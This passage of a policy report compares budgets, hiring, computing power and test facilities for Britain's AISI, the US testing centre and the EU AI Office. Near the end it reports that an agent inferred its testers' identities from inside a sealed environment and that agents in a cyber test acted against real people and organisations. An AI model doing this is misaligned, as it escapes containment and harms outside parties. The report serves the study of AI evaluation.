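| $27 million (2027 request) | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 240 | 185 |

At this cost per person, $15 million pays for at most 43 people, including managers and administrative staff, if none of it goes to computing power, contractors or grants.

Several assumptions are questionable, and some errors raise the estimate while others lower it. The institute admits that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. The ratio of 1.8 already covers NIST's internal running costs, so the extra 10% for overheads may count some of them twice.

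The allowance for computing looks much too low. An $84 million centre would spend about $5.7 million a year on computing, even though that is the main expense of running a test. If computing made up 30% of running costs instead of 8%, the equipped centre would cost about $100 million.

The institute also expects that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who built them for other work. That may be true of some tests, but cyber ranges soon become too easy, and a centre that has to keep rebuilding them can't spare many of those engineers.

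Other choices make the estimate too high for testing alone. The $84 million includes money for hackathons, work in international standards bodies and help setting up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks. The AI Action Plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them. Keeping only the two parts that deal with evaluations, standards and monitoring would reduce the total to between $55 million and $58 million under the institute's own rules.

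The institute's comparisons add little. Its $84 million figure is about £63 million, close to AISI's budget, but that is expected because the institute checked its staffing against AISI's. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it gave AI testing the same share of total government spending as Britain does, but testing a given model costs about the same whatever the size of the government.

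### The case against a larger budget

Even if the costing is right, the money might not produce more useful tests. Transformer argues that more funding, even at AISI's level, might not give the US centre the authority to do its job. No one in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to its findings. Ten more engineers would not have changed how the administration treated the centre's work. When the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline, with little effect on the decision. The administration had also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June.

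There is also a limit to how fast a small body can grow. Increasing the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million would mean expanding from 33 posts to 185. The centre would have to do this without a permanent director. One was hired and dismissed within days in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. This is close to what Pritchett and colleagues meant by premature load bearing, in which an organisation is given tasks before it has the capacity to do them.

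The centre may not need to do all the work itself. The Institute for Progress expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It also thinks companies already measure general capabilities well, so it suggests the centre needs few staff for that work.

These are good reasons to doubt that the centre needs $84 million next year, but much weaker reasons to leave it at $10 million, which pays for about 22 people to carry out its whole mandate. Support for expanding the centre extends to the political right, where City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued that it has the right focus but too little capacity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

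Increasing the centre's budget in steps would be more informative than one large jump. If it had $27 million for a year and its tests became no deeper, faster or more numerous, the case for $84 million would look weak. Britain may offer a similar comparison, since AISI's budget fell by 13% in April 2026 and should rise sharply once the £120 million arrives. If its testing hardly changed after either the cut or the increase, money was probably not the constraint. The comparison would be imperfect, because AISI could protect its testers from a cut by giving out fewer grants.

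### Money from the companies

The companies that make the models could easily afford to pay for testing them. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In Britain, the October package included £100 million of public money for a related project, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million more between them.

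EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of this is cash, so the lab can't use it to pay a biologist, and it can spend the credits only on the donor's products. If the figures use list prices, the credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value.

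The lab is separate from AISI and looks for pathogens, so the donors are not paying for tests of their own models. The conflict of interest would be greater at the US centre if the EPIC Act passed. The bill would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support parts of NIST, including the centre. A company could then help pay for staff programmes at a body that judges its products, and stop paying after a bad result.

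American drug regulation has dealt with a similar conflict since 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new medicines. In return, the FDA accepted review deadlines. The law also requires Congress to keep funding the agency, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

The fees did increase the FDA's capacity to review drugs. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that they had allowed the agency to increase its drug reviewers by about three-quarters in eight years. Over much the same period, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months to about 14. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that the number of staff had a large effect on approval speed and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for them.

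The evidence on independence is less favorable. The FDA negotiates each five-year renewal of the fees with the industry, which gives companies a say in its priorities. The accountability office also found that other FDA activities received a smaller share of the agency's resources after the fees began. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, the deadlines did more harm than the source of the money. AI testers already face a deadline whenever a company sets a release date.

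Drug companies pay the FDA because they can't sell a new medicine without its approval. AISI and the US centre don't give approvals, so neither has anything comparable to charge for. A legislature could still require every large developer to pay a levy set by a formula and collected by the treasury. That would make it hard for a company to punish an unwelcome finding by cutting its funding. Credits and voluntary gifts don't offer this protection, because the donor decides each time whether to renew them.

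## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A testing body with funding still has to find people who can test frontier models. Few people can, and the companies that build the models also want to hire them. Britain has built a technical team much faster than the EU, although the two recruit from overlapping labour markets.

### Headcounts

| When | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | About 30 technical staff | More than 140 in total (planned) |
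| December 2024 | More than 150 in total | About 85 in total, about 30 of them on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | About 250 in total, about 90 of them technical | More than 125 in total |
| Mid-2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140 in total, with 36 or just over 40 in the safety unit |

The AI Office's totals include its units for robotics, health and innovation policy, so it is fairer to compare AISI with the office's safety unit than with the whole office.

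The AI Security Institute (AISI) roughly tripled its technical staff between spring 2024 and August 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the number at about 90. AISI now gives the number as "100+", which suggests slower growth since then, though the true figure could be well above 100. If growth did slow, the reason may be that AISI's budget stopped rising at about the same time.

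In mid-2026, Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If AISI still had about 250 people, the US centre had at most about 80. The centre's budget suggests far fewer, since it would cover at most 43 posts at the Institute for Progress's estimated cost per post.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported that the office would have that many staff when it began work on 16 June. Six months after that date, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85. The office passed 140 about two years late. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave Parliament the 140 figure in June 2026.

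Announced posts are as hard to add up as announced money. In autumn 2025 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. That November, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for another 53. If the two plans did not overlap and the office had filled every post, it would have had more than 210 people. More recently, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, which may well be the same jobs as the 40 or so posts the Commission advertised for 2027.

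Virkkunen told Parliament in June that the safety unit had over 40 people, but a month later Stan said it had 36. The published counts come with no explanation for the difference. The June figure might include temporary staff or people who had not yet started, or a few people might have left. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units at 71 combined, which is compatible with either number. According to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times reported about 40 in late September.

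A gap of four or five people is small compared with the increases that others have called for. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech website AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the team to 160 people by 2030. Going from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 would take net growth of about 28 people a year. The 40 posts planned for 2027 may not provide that growth, because two units will share them and some are for lawyers and paralegals. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, nearly three times as many as they have.

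AI Founders predicts that the current team will enforce the rules selectively, mostly in response to complaints. It suggests that systematic enforcement would become realistic with about half of the 160.

Comparisons between these bodies also depend on who counts as technical. AISI reports "technical staff", whereas Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had "technical backgrounds", particularly in cybersecurity. The second description could include a former engineer who now writes policy.

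In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. The Pentagon had described the kinds of job that count as AI work, but it had not finished labelling those jobs in its personnel records and had no timetable for doing so. It therefore could not reliably say how many AI staff it had or forecast how many it would need. The audit has little bearing on how a small testing body manages its own staff, because a unit of 40 can easily count its engineers. It is more relevant to a government that wants to count its qualified testers across several departments, as the United States would if the energy and homeland security departments helped to build tests.

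### How each body hires

AISI's founders freed it from much of the civil service's usual procedure. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this let it work like one of the "great startups within government". It can pay more than typical civil service jobs and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

AISI used this freedom early. In less than three months it hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier AI companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They say the British and American institutes both treated hiring such people as a key measure of performance. Pritchett and colleagues would probably object to that measure, because a body can score well on it before it has tested anything. The early hiring does at least show that AISI could attract people with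 the right background.

The AI Office has to recruit under the Commission's rules, which involved many steps in its latest round. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications in July for contract posts in 2027. Applicants had to be EU citizens with thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. They had to register in the database of the EU's central recruitment office and also send the AI Office a separate form by 8 September.

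Applicants then wait for a post to become vacant, when officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment.

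Applicants can face a long wait. In the first round for technology specialists, applications closed on 27 March 2024 and interviews were likely to run from late spring to autumn, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute. Someone who applied at the deadline could have waited six months for an interview. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

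The citizenship rule also reduces the number of candidates by excluding British and American researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI talent was already very small. Many in that pool move to the United States for higher pay or prefer to live in an AI hub such as London or Paris. There is also pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule requires this balance and attributed the pressure to an unstated political preference.

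AISI can therefore recruit many of the people the AI Office wants, but the AI Office can't recruit AISI's British or American staff. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit. These moves are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the two bodies compete for the same people.

The AI Office has hired good specialists despite the Commission's rules. It recruited 27 in its two hiring rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner, from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller, from Google. Senior posts have been harder to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the following autumn, more than a year after the office opened, that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still empty. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford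 professor, as chief scientific adviser.

Petropoulos and Reddel warned against filling the adviser's post from within the Commission, because they thought nobody there was likely to have the right scientific background. They also argued that a weak appointment would make later hiring harder, because good researchers want to work for someone they respect. If they are right, an empty senior post deprives the office of one person's work and also makes it harder to recruit others.

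In the United States, most agencies' pay offers are limited by the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which is $195,200 in Washington. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring by letting an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates for jobs where there is a severe shortage, but it doesn't raise the pay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone from a university or non-profit organisation for up to two years, extendable to four. Private companies can't lend staff under that law, so the centre can't use it to borrow engineers from OpenAI or Google.

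Candidates for the US centre must also consider whether it will last. It has lost two directors this year, and no law guarantees its existence. Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law would make it more stable, which might help it attract staff. Even so, the centre has kept some very strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

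### The gap in pay

The AI Office's 2024 pay examples show that expertise adds little to pay. A specialist with two years of experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month. More than five years of experience would raise that to €4,670. Having two children under six would add another €1,500, about three times as much as the extra experience.

By autumn 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million, and in a few cases hundreds of millions. The highest advertised EU salary is therefore at most 12% of a seven-figure package, and the American ceiling is at most about 20%. EU staff pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller than these percentages suggest, but the companies still pay several times as much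 after tax.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. At present budgets, they could do this for only a few people. If AISI paid 100 technical staff $1 million each, it would spend $100 million, more than its yearly budget. Half that pay would still take more than half the budget, before any spending on computing power.

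A public testing body therefore needs people who will accept a large pay cut. Some will, because they care about the work or want to influence policy. Small differences in government pay can still matter, because someone who has already decided to leave industry may choose between London and Brussels partly on salary.

### Evidence on pay and recruitment

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, experimentally tested the effect of government pay on recruitment. In 2011 Mexico's federal government was recruiting 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. It advertised the jobs at 106 recruitment sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month at some and 3,750 at others. The higher-wage sites were chosen at random, so differences in recruitment between the two groups should reflect pay rather than location.

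The higher wage, 33% above the lower one, brought in 26% more applications and raised the share of selected candidates who ended up in the job by 35%. Multiplying the two effects gives about 70% more posts filled. The researchers estimated that each 1% of extra pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2.15%.

Higher pay also attracted better applicants. Those at the better-paid sites scored higher on intelligence tests and on motivation for public service, had more experience and earned more in their existing jobs. Higher pay could instead have attracted people who cared mainly about money. In the researchers' theoretical model, it would do so if ability and motivation were unrelated in the population. The Mexican results fit a version of the model in which abler people also tend to be more motivated.

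The estimate of 2.15% won't apply to AI testers. The experiment compared two modest wages for a local job and didn't test what happens when a rival employer pays ten times as much. Raising the AI Office's top advertised salary by a third, to $160,000, would still leave it far below what the companies pay. The raise might bring in many more people or hardly any.

The findings on the later stages of hiring seem more useful. Much of the benefit of higher pay in Mexico came from making it easier to reach selected candidates again after screening. Candidates for the AI Office also drop out while they wait, so a faster procedure might keep some of them even if pay stayed the same. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that people were much less likely to accept jobs that were far away or in less attractive places, and that higher pay partly made up for this. Brussels has a milder form of this problem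 because it competes with cities where more AI researchers want to live.

In Mexico, the sites that offered higher pay attracted applicants who were more able and no less committed. This weakens the argument that low salaries keep out people who don't care about the mission. The argument might still hold for AI, where some applicants may want a government job mainly as a step towards a company, but its supporters would need separate evidence for that.

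### Evidence on competence and results

Hiring better people is worthwhile only if they improve results. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied this in US federal purchasing in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*. They explain in a VoxEU summary of an earlier version that they used service and construction contracts worth more than $25,000 that federal agencies awarded between 2010 and 2015. They compared each office's delays and cost overruns with its competence, which they measured from a survey of federal employees covering skills, incentives and cooperation.

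NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the most competent offices, but they had worse delays and overruns than the least competent agencies because their contracts were more complex. Comparing agencies directly is therefore misleading, so the researchers looked at what happened to an office's contracts after an employee died. A death can make an office less competent without changing how difficult its contracts are, which helps to isolate the effect of competence.

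They found that raising every office to the level of one at the 90th percentile would have reduced the average overrun by $102,619 per contract and the average completion time by 54.4 days, saving about $13.5 billion across all the contracts. Deaths of relatively young, highly paid office staff did the most damage. Cooperation within an office seemed to matter more than its employees' skills or incentives.

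A government can't use these figures to estimate how much a good AI tester is worth. Purchasing officers choose suppliers and monitor contracts, and the study measured costs and delays, but an AI evaluation may finish on time and still be wrong. The method also assumes that staff deaths affect contracts only by changing the office's competence, though colleagues' grief might also slow the work.

Ranking government AI safety bodies by the number of models they test could put the best one last. A competent institute will probably attempt harder evaluations, with longer agent runs and more elicitation, and may therefore finish fewer of them.

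The result on cooperation also matters here because evaluating biological risk requires a biologist, a machine-learning engineer and a security specialist to work closely together, and a famous researcher can't replace that team. High turnover may hurt both by removing skilled people and by breaking up groups that have learned to work together. Under the AI Office's six-year limit, even contract staff who want to stay must find another kind of post or leave.

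### Hiring from the companies

Many of the people with the right skills used to work for the companies whose models they now test. At AISI, chief technology officer Jade Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team, and chief scientist Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind. Staff hired from these companies may still own shares in their former employer, have friends there, hope to go back or share its view of which risks are serious. A staff full of former company employees could therefore weaken the case for having a public tester.

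The usual defence of hiring from frontier companies is that few other people can do the work. Elicitation in particular is a practical skill that people learn by working on frontier models, most of which those companies control. AISI also recruits from universities and non-profit laboratories, but a rule against hiring anyone from a frontier company would have excluded several of its leaders.

Some evidence suggests that former company staff aren't lenient with the industry. According to Transformer, documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found. This evidence is weak because companies decide what goes into those documents, and it can't show whether the testers overlooked anything.

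Financial ties are the easiest part of the problem to address. US law generally forbids federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and the European Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new AI posts. A body can require new staff to sell their shares or bar them from working on their former employer's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, but Uuk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for stock market listings, which should make selling easier.

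Barring staff from testing certain models is hard for a small team. Suppose a body has three people who can attack a model's biological safeguards, and two came from the same company. If neither can test that company's models, one person has to do all the work on some of the most important systems. A larger team can apply strict rules more easily.

Hopes of a future job are harder to police. Banning staff from joining an AI company for a year or two after they leave government would reduce the temptation to please one, but it would also put off applicants who already face a large pay cut. The best compromise is probably to require staff to sell their shares and declare any talks about future jobs, and to have more than one person review each result. Staff may still share their former employer's assumptions, a risk that a body can reduce by also hiring from universities, intelligence agencies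 and public health.

### Is staff the binding constraint?

AISI and the AI Office began work within eight months of each other and wanted to hire similar specialists, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on hiring rules. AISI could pay above the normal scale and hire from almost anywhere, and by autumn 2025 it had about 90 technical staff. The AI Office could do neither, and its safety unit still has only about 40 people, including non-technical staff.

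Besides having different hiring rules, AISI started with more than twice as much money as the AI Office, is in London, and could concentrate on advanced models because it had no law to enforce. The AI Office might therefore have remained smaller even with AISI's hiring rules.

The first test of whether technical staff are the binding constraint is whether they are expensive, and both bodies show signs that they are. AISI has had to pay its specialists more than ordinary civil servants, and the AI Office, which has less freedom over pay, left senior posts empty for months. Those vacancies are the best evidence that rules or salaries were a problem apart from the size of the budget, because more money alone doesn't fill a post that already exists.

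The AI Office also gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, contractors and, to some extent, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations often seek outside help when they are short of staff, but consulting outside experts would be sensible even with a full team, so this is weaker evidence of a shortage than the vacancies are.

The 40 posts planned for 2027 should help to distinguish between the possible causes. If the Commission fills them quickly with capable people, the office mainly lacked the money for more posts. If many stay empty, its pay and procedures are the more likely problem. The number of technology specialists hired will be more informative than the total, because the Commission could fill the legal and administrative jobs and still lack testers.

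To show that a lack of staff was what limited a safety body's testing, its new testers would need to produce more evaluations, or deeper ones, within months of arriving. Filling every post wouldn't be enough to show this. AISI's growth doesn't settle the question, because its budget and its access to models changed over the same period.

The US centre's budget seems to limit its hiring before the labour market does. The centre has attracted excellent people to some of the roughly 33 posts it can afford. If Congress granted the president's budget request for 2027, the centre would have to find about 26 more people, many of them specialists, under a federal pay ceiling and without a permanent director.

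## Computing power and test facilities

New testers also need computing power, and governments tend to announce the funding for it as one large sum. It can cover three kinds of work: running a company's model through the company's own interface, running an open-weight model on government machines, and training or modifying models for research. A public supercomputer helps only with the last two, so a government can spend heavily on hardware without making the leading closed models easier to test.

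### What each kind of work needs

A closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra normally stays on servers that its developer controls, and testers send it prompts over a secure connection. The developer supplies the AI chips. Testers need an account, money or credits to pay for usage, and ordinary servers to host whatever the model works on, such as a simulated company network.

Running an open-weight model requires chips with enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. The chips in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, have 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, so the model would need at least 11 of them, plus a few more for the text it is processing. A testing body could rent that many from a cloud company. Controlling the machines also keeps the test questions private, because a test run through a developer's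 interface can show the developer what the testers are looking for. AISI has compared several open-weight models, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking tasks.

Research that trains models takes far more chip time. The number of calculations needed to train a language model from scratch is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A fairly small model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens needs about 2 × 10^22 calculations. One chip doing 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would take about 14,000 hours, and researchers usually have to train several versions to compare. AISI does some research of this general kind. In October 2026 it reported that filtering dangerous material out of protein models' training data worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

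### Announced and delivered computing power

The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the AI Research Resource (a group of public machines for AI research) and Britain's exascale programme. An exascale computer can do at least 10^18 calculations a second.

In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, saying that nobody had budgeted for them: £800 million for an exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. The government revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The cancelled plans and about £300 million for the Resource's first machines had totalled £1.6 billion, so AISI's figure probably dates from before the cancellation and describes planned spending more than working computers.

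Isambard-AI formally opened in July 2025 with 5,448 chips. Running nonstop, they could provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the smallest route for outside users offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months, and the largest up to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

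An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours is about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity, equivalent to running 160 chips all year. The size of AISI's share is not public. "Priority access" could mean a reserved block of chips or only a better place in the queue, and AISI might use less than one large science project does.

A bigger share would help AISI's research and its tests of open-weight models, but not its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, because Isambard-AI can't run that model without its weights, which OpenAI keeps private. The £1.5 billion therefore does little to help the tests that most need to finish before a release.

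The US centre has no comparable promise of computing time. The centre's $15 million for 2026 would include about $1 million for computing under the Institute for Progress' costing rules. A third of the $15 million came from a temporary loan intended partly for building evaluation tools and testing models.

The Energy Department owns several of the world's fastest supercomputers and runs laboratories that can handle nuclear secrets. It and ten of its laboratories joined a testing taskforce that the centre set up in November 2024, but there is no public figure for how much computing time the centre has received from them. NIST has also built up its test material. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform would supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Unpublished data reduces the risk of leaked answers.

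The EU and its member states jointly fund a network of supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale machine. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply to use them. There is no public figure for the computing time set aside for the AI Office's safety unit. The unit can manage without its own chips as long as it tests models through their providers' interfaces. If it used its power to demand a model's weights, it would need a secure machine big enough to run them.

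### What an agent test costs

A simple formula gives the cost of running an agent through a test:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

The price per token is easier to estimate from the cost of real runs than from list prices. Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. An agent also rereads its growing record at every step, and companies usually give a large discount on text the model has just processed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run that used all 50 million therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens.

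The table assumes a cautious price of $1.20 and ten attempts at each task. The two cyber tests have 78 tasks, the number of narrow hacking tasks in one AISI analysis. The week-long test is hypothetical.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, low limit | 78 | 10 | 2.5 million | $2,340 |
| Cyber tasks, high limit | 78 | 10 | 50 million | $46,800 |
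| Week-long tasks | 20 | 10 | 1 billion | $240,000 |

These costs cover one complete run of each test. Trying five set-ups during elicitation would multiply them by five. But many attempts end before reaching the limit, so the actual cost of the cyber tests would probably be lower. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the high-limit test would cost $7,800.

A testing body could save money by setting a low token limit, but its results would understate what models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low limit also hides progress,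 because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

Costs will rise as models take on longer work. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software engineering. In a test on health questions, extra tokens stopped helping early, probably because a model can't check its answers to those questions the way it can check whether a program runs.

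Even so, a very hard test can be cheap to run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median cost of $168 for each successful attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. Twelve runs at that price come to about $2,000, or a day and a half of one employee's time at the Institute for Progress' rate. Building the range took five months, so even if one person had built it alone, the labour would have cost about 70 times as much as the runs.

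The runs also take a long time, and extra money may not shorten them. The median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours. Testers can run several attempts at once, but each agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. AISI tested the newer model from 10 to 13 November, so it would not have had time to repeat an attempt that failed for a technical reason on the last day.

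### Stopping a test early

AISI has written a free tool, optstop, that reduces the number of attempts in the formula. Testers normally fix that number in advance, so they may keep repeating a task long after its result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the alternative as continuing to repeat a task where uncertainty is high and stopping where it is low.

As results come in, the tool recalculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses 97% intervals and stops testing when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. The tool applies such a rule to repeated attempts at one task and to groups of tasks. For a group, it uses a statistical model that lets results on one task inform the estimates for others. The tool can also stop testing when an interval is still wide but has almost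 stopped narrowing.

Success rates near 50% take the most attempts to measure to a given precision. In simple random sampling, the number of attempts needed is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a model that succeeds half the time needs about five times as many attempts as one that succeeds 95% of the time.

Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. A model that succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers might conclude that it can't carry out the attack. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so stopping requires much more evidence.

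Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most of which had 200 questions and 10 attempts at each. He ran every test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The savings on agent tests will probably be smaller. Pilditch used public question sets and writing tasks with models such as GPT-4o. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, and he checked it separately. An expensive agent test may include only a few attempts at each task, which leaves little to cut. The tool also can't reduce the tokens each attempt needs. But if one attempt costs $1,200, as in the week-long test above, dropping even 20 of the 200 attempts saves $24,000.

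AISI's decision to build optstop is weak evidence that computing power limits its tests, since organisations tend to build tools to work around their shortages. The limit could equally be time, because AISI also cites fast release cycles as a reason for the tool.

### Is 8% enough?

The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year for its $84 million centre. If the centre tested 20 models a year and ran the high-limit cyber test and the week-long test once on each, it would spend the whole allowance at the prices above, leaving nothing for elicitation, biology tests or research on open-weight models. The present centre's notional $1 million would cover the same two tests on three models.

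The allowance could be enough for a centre that mostly ran shorter tests, but it also has to pay for the AI that employees use in their own work. The allowance comes to about $30,800 a year for each post, or $123 a working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for an entire post.

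This spending has grown very fast. Fortune (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher was using a little over $600 a day in mid-August, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same rapid growth. If each of AISI's 100 or so technical staff used $2,400 a day, the bill would be $60 million (about £45 million) a year, well over half of AISI's annual budget.

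Evaluators probably don't need that much. OpenAI's researchers have little reason to economise, because the company sells the models and their use costs it less than list price. Its figure also measures how much AI researchers use, which may be more than they need. But evaluators do much of the same work, including writing software, running experiments and reading long logs. Even $600 a day per person would come to $150,000 a year, or 39% of the base, compared with the 8% that the Institute for Progress allows. The 8% looks workable only if staff use agents lightly or somebody else pays.

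Secrecy may also limit how much evaluators can use agents. If a tester uses one company's model to read the logs of a rival's unreleased model, the rival's secrets go to the first company's servers. A body could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, which would make Isambard-AI more useful to it.

Companies sometimes let evaluators use their models for free. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has accepted free access and credits from developers. AISI publishes estimates of what its test runs cost, but these don't show who paid. Free use of the model under test seems less troubling than a cash gift, because the company has to provide access anyway. The danger is that the company may limit tokens or speed. AISI's results show that a tight limit makes a model look less capable, so a company could get a better safety finding by lowering the limit.

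### Facilities that take time to build

A safety body with enough money can buy tokens within minutes, but building a good cyber range takes months. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

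The range also has to contain the agent being tested. In April 2026 AISI described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity from inside a sealed test environment. Agents in a later cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI reported in October that it had made its environment more secure but still had work to do. Securing a range adds to its cost and may delay tests even when the range is otherwise ready.

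Biology laboratories take even longer to set up. A body needs premises, safety approvals and trained staff, and volunteers in an uplift study may need weeks in the laboratory. These studies use harmless stand-in tasks, so they can often take place in an ordinary university laboratory instead of a high-containment one, which takes years to build. Some evaluations don't need a laboratory. For example, AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description, which requires only computers and people who can judge the result.

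Classified sites may be the hardest facilities to create. Detailed tests of nuclear knowledge can contain secrets, so the people writing them need security clearance and the computers must be on a protected network. The developer of a closed model also has to agree to put a copy on that network. The US centre can borrow such facilities from the Energy Department, and AISI has close links to British intelligence. The AI Office would have to rely on member states, because the EU has no nuclear weapons laboratories of its own.

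### The F-35 simulator

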